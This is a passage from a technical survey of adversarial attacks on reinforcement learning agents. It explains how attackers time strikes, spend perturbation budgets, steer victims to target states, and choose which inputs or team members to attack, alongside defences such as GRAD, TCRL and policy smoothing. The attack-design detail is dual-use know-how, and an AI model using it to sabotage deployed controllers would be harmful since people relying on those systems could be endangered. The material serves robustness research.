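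The agents that used RIAL were much harder to attack. In PredatorPrey and the small TrafficJunction game, no attack significantly reduced the number of prey caught or increased collisions, although some delayed the agents and so reduced their return. In the large TrafficJunction game, the max–min ratio, which had been nearly useless against shared observations, did the most harm at a rate of 0.75. It lowered the return from −25.8 to −32.8, even though the recorded share of changed actions rounded to zero. The attack may have worked partly by changing the victims' outgoing messages, which also depend on what they receive, or the drop may have been due to chance.

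The new methods improved the attack in half of the 30 scenarios. This result does not isolate the effect of timing, because the new attacks also differed from the older rules in their choice of victim, messages and perturbation. The older rules chose messages at random and used the untargeted loss.

A separate comparison of loss functions comes closer to isolating the effect of which agent is attacked and when. In the large TrafficJunction game at a rate of 0.25, the gradient rule reduced the return to −31.1 with the untargeted loss and −169.8 with the weighted loss. The agents had only two actions, so both losses pushed them towards the same alternative, and the difference probably comes mostly from which agents the attacker chose and when it struck. In the small version, the returns were much closer, at −2.82 and −3.62.

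The thresholds, calibrated on episodes without attacks, did not control the attack rate reliably. Each attack sends the agents into different states, which changes the scores and therefore the number of later attacks. So Standen and colleagues grouped the results by the actual attack rate.

### One harmless error, two fatal ones

An attacker who has perfect Q-values and can force any action can still miss the best attack completely by using a threshold rule. For example, suppose a walking robot is either steady or wobbling. It takes five steps and earns 1 point for each, unless it falls. A wrong action while it is steady makes it wobble but doesn't reduce its reward. The robot recovers if its next action is right, but if that action is also wrong, it falls, receives a reward of −10, and the episode ends.

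The robot begins steady and always picks the right action. At step 1, a right action leads to a return of 5. A wrong action also leads to 5, because a Q-value is the expected return if the robot follows its normal policy afterwards, and under that policy it recovers. The action gap is therefore zero, as it is in every steady state. Without an attack the robot never wobbles, so an attacker who strikes only when the gap exceeds some positive threshold never strikes.

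The budget equation finds the attack because it values each state by what the attacker can still do there. With two strikes left at step 1, the choices are

strike: 1 + (−10) = −9

wait: 1 + (−9) = −8

If the attacker strikes, the robot earns its point and starts to wobble, and the second strike makes it fall. If the attacker waits, the robot earns a point and the attacker can carry out the same plan one step later, so the attacker strikes immediately. With only one strike, the return is 5 whatever the attacker does.

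Simulating one forced action would also miss this attack, but simulating two in a row would find it. Pong and Breakout seem to be real examples, since Sun and colleagues needed at least two strikes to stop the paddle from catching the ball. The range rule still worked in those games with more strikes, probably because a single error in a real game usually does a little harm. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem for attacks on consecutive steps by choosing when to begin based on the predicted total reduction in Q-values over the whole run. It could still miss a plan that needs two errors several steps apart.

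A learned attacker can find such plans only if it tries them during training. If it forces errors at random half the time, it will try a particular run of two errors about once in four attempts, but a run of ten only about once in a thousand.

### Testing the rules against a known answer

Researchers usually test a timing rule by attacking the moments it selects and measuring the fall in return. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this reveals false alarms but can miss dangerous moments with low scores. They propose a direct measure, the true criticality of step t:

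c(t, n) = expected return under the normal policy − expected return after n random actions from step t

Grushin and colleagues estimate c(t, n) by saving the state of a simulator at step t, running it many times from there with n random actions, and comparing the results with the normal run. For the wobbling robot, c(1, 1) is 0. Two random actions are both wrong a quarter of the time, so c(1, 2) is a quarter of the 14 points lost in a fall, or 3.5. The measure therefore detects the danger that the action gap misses, provided n is at least 2. The researchers knew of no existing score that took n into account.

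They compared true criticality with versions of the range on Pong and another Atari game, Beamrider. The relationship was noisy, and on Pong a higher score did not always mean a more critical moment. On Beamrider, with no attacker present, the score just before the agent lost a life was among the top 5% in 47% of cases for one agent and 22% for another. The range is therefore much better than chance at finding dangerous moments, but it misses more than half of them at that threshold.

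True criticality is a good check on a score, but it averages over random actions, whereas an attacker would choose the worst ones. A test of timing rules for attackers should use the budget equation as its standard. On a problem small enough to solve, the equation gives V(k), the lowest return possible with k strikes. If a rule's choice of moments gives a return of U(k) instead, its efficiency is

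E(k) = [V(0) − U(k)] / [V(0) − V(k)]

For one strike on the five-step robot, the range rule is 100% efficient. The maximum rule, with a threshold that selects only step 1, is 1/13 (about 8%) efficient. For two strikes on the wobbling robot, the range rule scores 0% and a two-step simulation scores 100%.

Every timing rule should be tested on the same victim, with the same knowledge of it and the same limit of k strikes. In the first round, the attacker should be able to force any action, so that the results depend only on how well each rule finds the moments that matter. The second round should use real perturbations, with the same method of computing them and the same cap on their size for every rule. A rule that does well in the first round but badly in the second finds important moments when the victim is too hard to sway. The tests should also include random timing and unbroken runs of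 attacks, because a complicated rule that cannot beat them is of little use.

For a large network, V(k) is unknown, so researchers would have to replace it with the lowest return that any known attack achieves with k strikes. This makes every rule look at least as efficient as it is but does not change the rules' ranking, because the denominator is the same for all of them.

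## How strength should be measured and spread over time

Finding the right moment helps an attacker only if it can make a large enough change there. Models disagree about how to limit the size of those changes. Let δₜ be the change at step t and ‖δₜ‖ its size. The main options are

per-step cap: ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step

pooled budget: ‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δ_L‖ ≤ B

change limit: ‖δₜ − δₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ε̄ at every step

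A per-step cap suits an attacker whose equipment has a maximum output. A pooled budget suits an attacker with a limited supply of a resource such as energy, and a change limit suits one whose interference can only build up and fade gradually.

### The same total, spent differently

An attack needs a strength of 0.3 to make the five-step robot fall from the bridge at step 3, and 0.1 to cause an error at any other step. The table gives the most damaging attack under several limits. Where there is a limit on how much the strength can change between steps, the attack has to build up from a strength of zero just before step 1.

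| Limit | Changes at steps 1 to 5 | Total | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per step | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.4 in total | 0.1, 0, 0.3, then the robot falls | 0.4 | −9 |
| 0.3 per step, changing by at most 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, then the robot falls | 0.6 | −10 |
| 0.3 per step, changing by at most 0.05 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 0.4 in total, changing by at most 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

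A cap of 0.2 still protects the bridge, but an attacker who can distribute the same total of 0.4 freely makes the robot fall. A proof that the robot withstands any change of up to 0.2 would be correct but would not cover this attacker.

In general, a guarantee for a per-step cap of ε covers an attacker with a pooled budget only if the whole budget is at most ε, because a larger budget would let the attacker exceed ε at one step. A guarantee for a total budget of B covers an attacker with a cap of ε per step over L steps only if Lε ≤ B.

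The measured strength of an attack also depends on how its changes are added up. Some researchers sum the squares and require √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_L‖²) ≤ B. Four changes of 0.1 then use 0.2 of the budget B, while one change of 0.3 uses 0.3. Under a plain sum, the four small changes would use more than the single large one, 0.4 compared with 0.3. The sum of squares matches the KL divergence for normally distributed noise, so it is the natural choice when the risk of detection limits the attacker.

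A pooled budget fits into the same kind of equation as a limited number of strikes. If b is the amount left, the lowest return the attacker can force is

V(s, b) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ b of Σ π(a | s + δ) Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, b − ‖δ‖) ]

Unlike a number of strikes, b can take any value, so a program has to round it to a grid or learn an approximation.

### Planning how to spend a budget

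*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai et al., 2019) is an early comparison of the two kinds of limit, using attacks on actions. It presents a myopic attack and a look-ahead attack, both of which need white-box access to the victim and a copy of its environment.

The myopic attack has a strength cap of b at each step and cannot save unused strength for later. It chooses δₜ to minimize the current reward plus all future rewards, assuming that no further attacks will follow.

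The look-ahead attack has a budget of B for a window of H steps. At each step, it

1. simulates the rest of the window and uses gradients to propose a change at every step;
2. measures the size of each proposed change;
3. shrinks this list of sizes until it fits the budget, which gives each step its share;
4. scales each proposed change down to its share;
5. carries out only the change for the current step, subtracts its size from the budget and plans again.

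Shrinking the list is a projection, which finds the closest list that satisfies the limit. If the limit applies to the plain sum, the projection subtracts the same amount from every size and replaces negative results with zero. With a limit of 0.4, proposed sizes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.3, 0.1 and 0. If the limit applies to the root of the summed squares, the projection multiplies every size by the same factor, giving about 0.34, 0.20 and 0.07. Limiting the plain sum therefore concentrates the attack on fewer steps than limiting the root of the summed squares. Within a step, the same choice determines whether the attack concentrates on one motor or spreads over several.

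Lee and colleagues set b = B/H so that both attacks had the same strength available over a window. Their main test was Lunar Lander, a game in which the victim fires engines to land a spacecraft. With B = 3 and H = 5, only the look-ahead attack reduced the reward. With B = 5, the myopic attack also had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack did severe damage. Its advantage shrank at larger budgets, as both attacks approached their maximum harm. Spreading the same B over ten steps instead of five generally weakened the attack.

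In one episode, the look-ahead attack put most of its strength into the vertical direction. The spacecraft touched down, then lifted off again and hovered, wasting fuel. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that an attack can look harmless under a uniform cap and become serious when the attacker redistributes the same total strength.

However, the projection is not an optimal way to use a budget. Suppose an attacker proposes exactly the changes needed to fool the five-step robot at each step, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, but has a budget of only 0.4. The plain-sum projection subtracts 0.06 from each, leaving 0.24 on the bridge and 0.04 elsewhere. Every change is now too small and the return stays at 5, although a better plan would reduce it to −9. This problem is less serious for the continuous actions that Lee and colleagues attacked, because a weaker push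 usually still does some harm.

Their budget also refills at the end of every window, so it limits an attack's average strength over time rather than its total over an episode. The attacker can save strength for a few steps, but not for a decisive moment much later.

### Limits on change between steps

Both a cap and a pooled budget let an attacker push hard one way at one step and equally hard the other way at the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, consider this unrealistic for disturbances such as wind, which usually blows in a similar direction from one moment to the next. Their temporally coupled attacker has to satisfy two inequalities, where s̃ₜ is the false state shown to the victim:

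‖sₜ − s̃ₜ‖ ≤ ε

‖(sₜ − s̃ₜ) − (sₜ₊₁ − s̃ₜ₊₁)‖ ≤ ε̄

The same definition applies to altered actions. Two changes of size at most ε cannot differ by more than 2ε, so the second inequality has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε. Liang and colleagues mostly used ε̄ = ε/5, so an attack needs ten steps to go from full strength in one direction to full strength in the opposite direction.

To find the worst coupled attack, the attacker's state must include its previous change:

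V(s, δ) = min over permitted δ′ of Σ π(a | s + δ′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, δ′) ]

where δ′ is permitted if ‖δ′‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ′ − δ‖ ≤ ε̄.

Liang and colleagues tested policies on five simulated robots and found that those trained to withstand ordinary attacks often did badly under coupled ones. A policy trained with WocaR, a leading defence, kept its balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side when the attacker kept pushing in the same direction. Tightening the change limit to 0.02 made the attack on WocaR more effective, and loosening it restored some of the victim's return.

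The worst coupled attack cannot do more damage than the worst ordinary attack with the same ε, because an ordinary attacker can also use any coupled attack. But these attackers were learned, so they could miss the worst case. Liang and colleagues suggest that limiting how much the perturbation can change between steps narrows the search and so helps the attacker find a strong strategy. Their result therefore shows that the standard attackers had missed the worst case, not that coupled attacks are inherently more dangerous.

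Their defence, GRAD, treats training as a game between two growing collections of policies, one for the victim and one for the attacker. At each round, it

1. measures the average return for every pairing of victim and attacker;
2. finds an equilibrium, which is a random mixture for each side that neither can improve on using the policies collected so far;
3. trains a new victim against the attacker's mixture and a new attacker against the victim's mixture;
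4. adds both to the collections.

Liang and colleagues prove that this process approaches an equilibrium of the full game when episodes have a fixed length and the number of actions is finite. Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than that of the strongest earlier defence. Under attacks on a simulated humanoid's actions, it was 40% higher when the attacks were coupled and 17% higher when they were not. GRAD's main drawback is computing time, because each round requires training new policies.

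Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, trained policies against an adversary that could change the environment's physical parameters only slightly at each step. Their example is a pendulum whose rod changes mass or length as it gradually wears. On a scale where ordinary training scores 0 and an existing robust method, M2TD3, scores 1, adding this limit to M2TD3 raised its average score against slow changes to 2.9.

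The new policies scored 1.02 on average against the worst fixed parameters, about the same as M2TD3. But on a four-legged robot they scored −0.06, worse than M2TD3 and no better than ordinarily trained policies. Training a policy for gradual change may therefore leave it vulnerable to conditions that are bad from the start.

### A limit that loosens during the attack

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, extend coupled attacks to constrained reinforcement learning, in which a policy must earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate safety cost below a threshold. Their change limit grows during the attack:

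ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖δₜ₋₁‖

where α is between 0 and 1. This represents an attack that can intensify, but the limit never shrinks. If it starts at ε/5, α is 0.1 and the attacker uses its full strength, the limit reaches 2ε after 18 steps and then has no further effect. In a long episode, such an attacker is soon an ordinary one with a per-step cap.

The defence trains a network to estimate the highest safety cost an attacker could impose. It also limits how strongly successive rewards correlate and how abruptly their distribution changes, which is meant to make the reward harder for an attacker to predict. The formula for the worst cost allows any false state within ε and omits the change limit, so this part of the defence prepares for the broader, ordinary attacker.

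Xu and colleagues tested a simulated ball and car, which had to circle a hazard or run between safety boundaries. The table gives the average safety cost for a constrained policy without robust training and for one trained with TCRL. The maximum-cost attack has the same cap on the perturbation at each step, but no limit on how much the perturbation can change between steps.

| Task | Not robust: maximum-cost attack | Not robust: coupled attack | TCRL: maximum-cost attack | TCRL: coupled attack |
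|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 76.4 | 75.4 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| Ball, run | 10.6 | 241.5 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 25.6 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Car, run | 282.0 | 30.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

TCRL reduced the cost under both attacks on every task. But the coupled attack, which Xu and colleagues call the worst case, did less harm to the TCRL policies than the maximum-cost attack on all four tasks. One reason may be that the coupled attack also tried to reduce the reward. It did not succeed, as the TCRL policies earned more reward under this attack than without any attack, for example 900 instead of 760 for the running car. The results support TCRL as a defence, but the coupled attack was too weak to show how the policies would perform in a true worst case.

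### Attacks that depend on earlier perturbations

An attacker can also make each perturbation depend on earlier ones because this is useful, even when no constraint requires it. The Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT) generates each perturbation from recent states, actions and perturbations, using windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps. It favours perturbations that did more harm than average in similar states. The only constraint is an L² cap on the perturbation at each step.

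He and colleagues report that AAT did about 3% more harm than earlier attacks trained to reduce the victim's reward. On Pong, they tested it against 12 policies, covering three defences and four training algorithms, and it was the strongest attack on eight of them.

If the only limit is a per-step cap on attack strength, memory gives a worst-case attacker no advantage against a memoryless policy. AAT's use of history is therefore best understood as making a good attack easier to learn.

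### Whether a norm measures strength at all

All these limits measure a change by its norm, the size of the numerical difference between the true input and the altered one. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this is the wrong measure for images. Shifting every pixel slightly may add visible noise but leave each pedestrian in place, while deleting one pedestrian changes what the scene means and can still leave the image looking natural.

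The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic images step by step. The attacker trains the model to generate the next camera image from recent history. During the attack, the attacker uses the victim's Q-values to steer the model towards images that lead to bad actions, and another network to steer it away from unrealistic ones. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and might remove a pedestrian from the scene. SHIFT-I continues the false history and might show a car images in which it has already passed the crossing.

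The table compares these attacks with PA-AD, which has a per-step cap, on the Atari game Freeway, against a victim whose defence removes noise from images. A similarity of 1, the maximum, means the image is identical to the true one. An undefended agent earns a reward of about 34 when nobody attacks.

| Attack | Return | Actions changed | Similarity to true image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD, cap of 1/255 | 30.8 | 6.5% | 0.996 |
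| PA-AD, cap of 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 0.589 |
| PA-AD, cap of 15/255 and a change limit | 28.5 | 9.2% | 0.596 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.990 |

Raising PA-AD's cap fifteenfold made its images far less similar to the true ones but barely increased the harm, and adding a change limit made little difference. Both versions of SHIFT did much more harm than any version of PA-AD, and their images were far closer to the true ones than PA-AD's were under the larger cap.

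Part of the problem is the choice of norm. A Freeway image has 84 × 84 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 15/255 gives a change of 0.06 under the L∞ norm and 4.9 under the L² norm. Erasing an object of 20 pixels, each differing from the background by 0.5, gives a change of 0.5 under L∞ and 2.2 under L². Erasing the object is therefore the larger change under L∞ but the smaller under L². A more serious problem is that no norm can distinguish erasing an approaching car from erasing 20 equally bright pixels of scenery.

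*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* replaces the norm with three properties. An attack changes the meaning of a state if the nearest state that could really occur differs from the true one. It fits the history if that nearest state could have followed what the victim recently observed. It is faithful if the observations stay close to the true states. Existing attacks achieve at most two of these well. Small capped changes fit the history and stay faithful but do not change a state's meaning, SHIFT-O may make objects vanish abruptly, and SHIFT-I can drift far from the true states.

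SHIFT also makes tempo harder to measure. At a nominal attack rate of 0.25, SHIFT-O shows the victim true images at the remaining three quarters of the steps. At those steps, SHIFT-I stops steering the victim towards bad actions but has to keep generating false images that are consistent with the earlier ones. Counting only the steps with steering would greatly understate how much of the episode an attacker using SHIFT-I has to control.

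### What a norm makes it possible to prove

The main argument for norms is that they support proofs, because a norm defines a precise set of attacks. By contrast, nobody has a complete list of the states that could occur in a realistic driving scene, so a defender cannot check a policy against every plausible false image. Even SHIFT has to approximate realism with a trained network.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use this to guarantee a policy's total reward against an attacker with a pooled budget. They add up squares, as in √(Σ‖δₜ‖²) ≤ B, and let the attacker adapt to everything that has happened so far. The victim uses randomized smoothing, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ on every number it observes. If it reaches a given total reward with probability p when nobody attacks, then under attack it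 does so with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For p = 0.95, the guarantee is 74% if B = σ and 36% if B = 2σ.

This certificate covers an attacker who saves its budget for later steps. The proof shows that the worst case is an attacker who uses the entire budget at the first step, in an environment where that observation determines the outcome. The certificate also allows some of the victim's actions to change, whereas one built from separate guarantees for each step gives no useful bound on the total reward once one step fails. In a one-point version of Pong and a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed return of the smoothed policies was higher than the return undefended policies achieved under attack.

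The guarantee weakens quickly if the attack continues. A change of 0.1σ at each of 100 steps uses a budget of σ and leaves a guarantee of 74%. Over 2,500 steps it uses 5σ, and the guarantee falls below 0.1%. Kumar and colleagues also found that their certificates did not extend well to a full game of Pong. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains tighter guarantees and covers budgets based on plain sums, but it too finds that excessive noise lowers the policy's reward.

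These proofs do not resolve SHIFT's objection for images. Erasing the 20-pixel object from a single frame uses 2.2 of the budget. To keep B no larger than σ, the defender would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 2.2 to pixels whose brightness ranges only from 0 to 1, which would hide the game. The argument for norms is much stronger when the victim observes a few physical quantities, such as a cart's position and speed, because a change of a given size then has a similar meaning wherever it occurs.

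### What measurements on hardware could settle

The experiments on budgets and change limits described here took place in simulation, where researchers choose the limit. On a physical system, the attacker's equipment sets the limit, and a tester could measure it, for example by interfering with a robot's distance sensor.

The cap is the largest error the equipment can cause in one control step. The tester should measure it again after a long period at full output. If it has fallen, perhaps because a battery has run down, past attacks weaken future ones and the model needs a pooled budget. Comparing long, weak attacks with short, strong ones would show how to add up the changes over time. Adding their squares would be appropriate if, for example, the error grows in proportion to an electric current, because the power lost as heat grows with the square of the current. Lee and colleagues mention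 the energy needed to influence a motor as one possible meaning of their budget, but they did not measure it.

The time an error takes to build up determines the change limit ε̄. If the policy acts every 50 milliseconds and the error needs 200 milliseconds to reach full strength, ε̄ is about ε/4. If the error builds up and reverses within 10 milliseconds, a change limit would only exclude attacks that are possible.

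The tester could then calculate the worst return under each model and have skilled attackers try to push the return lower with the same equipment. An attack that does more harm than a model allows would rule that model out. If the attackers did less harm than predicted, that would be weaker evidence against the model, since they might have missed the best strategy.

These measurements would not apply to an intruder who edits sensor data in software. The intruder can replace any reading with any other valid one at every step, so the argument from wind is no reason to expect gradual changes. The remaining limits would be the risk of detection and which data the intruder can reach.

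## Which states, inputs and agents are attacked

Even an intruder who can write any value into a system's data can change only the data it can reach. A model of location describes which data the intruder can reach and which of that data it can choose to attack. The five-step robot, for example, is vulnerable to a false distance reading but not to a false battery reading. In larger systems, it is much harder to predict which states, inputs and agents matter.

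### Steering a victim to a target state

An attacker may care more about where the victim ends up than about its return. Lin and colleagues designed the enchanting attack for this purpose in 2017. At each step, the attacker

1. samples 2,000 sequences of future actions;
2. uses a video prediction model to predict the image each sequence would lead to;
3. keeps the 400 sequences that end closest to an image of the target state, samples new ones like them, and repeats;
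4. alters the observation so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence;
5. plans again from the state that follows.

To create a target, Lin and colleagues saved the game, took random actions for a set number of steps and recorded the final image. They then restored the game and tried to steer the victim to that image. On three of five Atari games, the attack came close enough to the target to count as a success more than 70% of the time within 40 steps. It did less well on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies made its predictions of future images less accurate.

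The result is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that an attacker can steer a policy, but it gives little evidence of how dangerous this is, because the targets were random and always reachable. Lin and colleagues also did not report how often the victim would have come as close to the target without an attack. Distance between images is a weak measure of success too, since a car just short of a wall looks much like one that has hit it.

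In a small, known environment, the attacker needs no prediction model. Let U(s, n) be the highest probability of reaching the target from s within n steps. It is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere when n = 0. Otherwise

U(s, n) = max over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ T(s′ | s, a) U(s′, n − 1)

This is the state-adversarial equation with the return replaced by the probability of arrival, and it can give a different result for the same policy. For example, a delivery robot might have two equally fast routes and normally avoid the one through a yard where a thief is waiting. An attack that sends it through the yard may leave its return unchanged while raising the probability of reaching the thief from 0 to 1.

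### Measuring the effect on a chosen property

Some harmful outcomes are sequences of events that no single target state describes. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) expresses them in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For example, P(F≤100 collision) is the probability of a collision within 100 steps. Other operators express conditions that always hold, or that hold until something else happens.

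One victim agent drives a taxi with limited fuel. An attack that lowers its reward might stop it from picking up a passenger, or from delivering one it has picked up. A formula can distinguish between these outcomes.

Gross and colleagues combine the policy with a complete model of the environment, then use a program called a model checker to compute the exact probability that the formula holds. To find the worst attack, they list the actions the policy could take in each reachable state after a permitted change to one chosen feature. The attacker's choice among those actions forms a Markov decision process, so the model checker can find the highest probability an attacker could achieve. They call a policy (ε, α)-robust if no attack with changes of up to ε shifts the probability by more than α.

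The table shows how much several attacks with ε = 1 raised the probability of an event. The gradient attacks use the fast gradient sign method.

| Event | Feature | Worst attack on the feature | Gradient attack on the feature | Gradient attack on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives on for ever with a passenger | "Done" flag | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Taxi drives on for ever without one | "Done" flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
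| Vehicle collides | Obstacle's x-coordinate | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Power grid blacks out | Non-renewable energy | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | Selling price | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0 |

An attacker who controls the "done" flag can trap a passenger in the taxi but cannot make the taxi drive around empty for ever. Altering every feature did not help to trap the passenger. Gross and colleagues explain that some properties require the victim to keep making certain correct decisions, and here the taxi must first collect the passenger. An ideal attacker with access to all the features would do at least as well as one with access to a single feature. Similarly, the worst constant attack does at least as much harm as any timed attack.

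These exact answers require a complete model of the environment and enough memory to store every reachable state. This is practical for a taxi on a small grid but not for a policy that sees camera images.

### When choosing states also chooses the moments

The attacks of Gross and colleagues always show the same false state for the same true state, and their victims have no memory. Choosing where to strike therefore also determines when. If K is the set of states in which the attacker alters the observation, then

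attack rate = Σ d(s) over all s in K

where d(s) is the share of steps that the victim spends in state s under the attack. A separate tempo parameter would describe the same choice twice.

A budget separates the two choices, because the best decision in a given state then also depends on the number of strikes remaining.

Memory has a similar effect. Suppose the robot acts on the average of its last two distance readings, the cap is 0.3, and the average must shift by 0.3 to cause an error on the bridge. The attacker then has to alter the readings at both step 2 and the bridge, because altering the bridge reading alone shifts the average by only 0.15. Whether the bridge is worth attacking therefore depends on whether the attacker altered the reading at step 2. Adding the previous reading to the state would merge location and tempo again, but it would require many more states.

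### Selecting parts of an observation

Changing a very small part of an image can be enough to mislead a policy. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested attackers who could see only a policy's inputs and action probabilities. On Breakout, changing about 0.01% of the input significantly reduced the performance of every policy tested. That would be about three of the 28,224 numbers in the Atari input that Huang and colleagues used.

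Whether concentrating an attack on fewer input numbers makes it stronger depends partly on which norm limits the perturbation. Under an L∞ cap of ε, the attacker can change each number by up to ε, regardless of how many others change. Under an L² cap of ε, the attacker can change a single number by ε, but can change each number by only about 0.17ε when spreading the perturbation evenly over 34 numbers.

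In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) use a simulated four-wheeled robot, which must reach a goal without touching hazards, to illustrate how concentrating a perturbation helps the attacker. The robot strayed slightly but still reached the goal when they spread the perturbation evenly over the observation. When they concentrated the same budget on the inputs that describe what lies ahead, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

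The paper also derives conditions for a successful attack, but these do not help to choose a location. They depend on the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the actions. As the paper defines it, this sum is always zero, because the probabilities total 1 before and after the attack.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), by the same group, tests AGMR, a method for choosing which inputs to attack. The victim is a simulated four-legged robot that observes 34 numbers, including its joint angles and speeds. The attacker trains a network to mark each number as critical or redundant. The attacker then changes critical numbers by βε and redundant ones by (1 − β)ε, in the direction given by the gradient.

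On flat ground, the robot's average reward was 0.975 without an attack, 0.623 under AGMR and 0.777 under the next strongest attack. AGMR also reduced the reward most on hills and among obstacles. But each average comes from only ten episodes with widely varying results, and on flat ground AGMR caused four falls, and so did each of two other attacks.

The experiment also does not show that selecting inputs caused the improvement. The paper computes β by applying the sigmoid function to a number between 0 and 1, so β stays between 0.5 and about 0.73, and the changes to critical numbers are at most about 2.7 times as large as the changes to the others. AGMR also learns from long-term reward, whereas the rival attacks consider only the current action. A fairer test would train the same attacker with and without the mask.

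### Ranking inputs and moments together

An input's importance can change during an episode. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* measures this in CyberStrike, a game in which an agent directs four hackers against a network of eight defended nodes. A node's defenders can knock out a hacker who attacks it, so the agent has to learn which nodes protect which others.

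The method collects 10,000 observations from trained policies and tries changing each of the 100 numbers in an observation. If a change alters the agent's action, a simulator plays out the rest of the episode without further interference. The method measures harm as the increase in the number of defending nodes left at the end.

For one policy, eight of the ten most damaging inputs described links in the defence network. The most damaging input indicated whether node 3 defended node 2. Hiding this link could lead the agent to attack node 2 too early and lose a hacker. But on average, altering this input in the first two steps helped the agent, while altering it at steps 10 and 15 did the most harm. Ranking inputs by their average effect over the whole episode would hide this effect of timing.

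The ranking covers only attacks that alter one input at one step, because the number of simulations would grow exponentially with the length of the attack chain. It would therefore miss errors that cause harm only in combination, such as the two needed to make the wobbling robot fall.

### Selecting a member of a team

When there are several agents, an attacker can choose which one to attack at each step. AdapAM, the method in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, trains one network to pick an agent from the current state and another to pick a harmful action for that agent. The attacker cannot see inside the victims' networks, so it trains substitutes to imitate them and uses these to compute a false observation. During training, however, it can control the chosen agent's actions directly, which is a considerable advantage for a black-box attacker.

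The table gives the share of games that ordinary teams won when the attacks continued at every step. The first three tasks are StarCraft battles and the last is simulated football.

| Task | No attack | AdapAM, one chosen agent | Random changes to all agents | Altered observations of a fixed agent | Direct control of a fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 100% | 0% | 6% | 32% | 25% |
| bane_vs_bane | 100% | 22% | 16% | 43% | 36% |
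| 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 28% | 23% | 47% | 39% |
| 3_vs_1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 21% | 16% |

AdapAM did more harm than an attacker with direct control of one fixed agent, which suggests that the choice of agent matters. The two attacks also chose harmful actions differently, so the choice of agent may not explain the whole difference. In the two largest teams, altering every agent's observations did more harm than AdapAM but was much easier to detect. In 27m_vs_30m, a detector's F1 score (1 is perfect detection) was 0.91 for the attack on all agents and 0.36 for AdapAM.

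An attacker that switches between agents needs access to all of them, even if it alters only one at a time. An intruder who has broken into a single robot cannot switch, so a limit of one agent per step models a very different attacker from a limit of one agent per episode.

The number of agents can matter as well as their identity. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teams trained to earn reward while keeping a safety cost low. Their attacker alters the observations of m randomly selected agents, each by at most ε. It looks for harmful actions on the assumption that the remaining agents will respond in the way that best limits the danger. For the increase in safety cost from a one-step attack, they prove the limit

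2m²εLc [ p + γ/(1 − γ) ]

where L is the largest rate at which a policy's output changes with its input, c limits the influence of one agent on safety, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step.

Tripling the number of agents multiplies this limit by nine, while tripling ε triples it. In the experiments, the harm grew much more slowly than the limit. The table shows the rise in safety cost above its normal level when Zhu and colleagues attacked teams of six agents on a simulated hand-manipulation task.

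| Training method | Normal cost | Rise with 1 agent attacked | 2 agents | 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 40.4 | 60.3 | 63.7 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 19.1 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 8.4 | 16.2 | 19.9 |

Attacking three agents instead of one made the rise 1.6 to 3.2 times as large. The average reward was above its normal level in all 12 cases, so a test based on reward alone would not have detected the danger.

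Random selection also leaves the worst case unknown. Six agents form only 20 groups of three, so a tester could attack each one. The number of agents would be enough to describe the attack if all the groups gave similar results, but the model would also have to specify which agents were attacked if attacking one group did far more harm than attacking the others.

### Whether location is worth modelling

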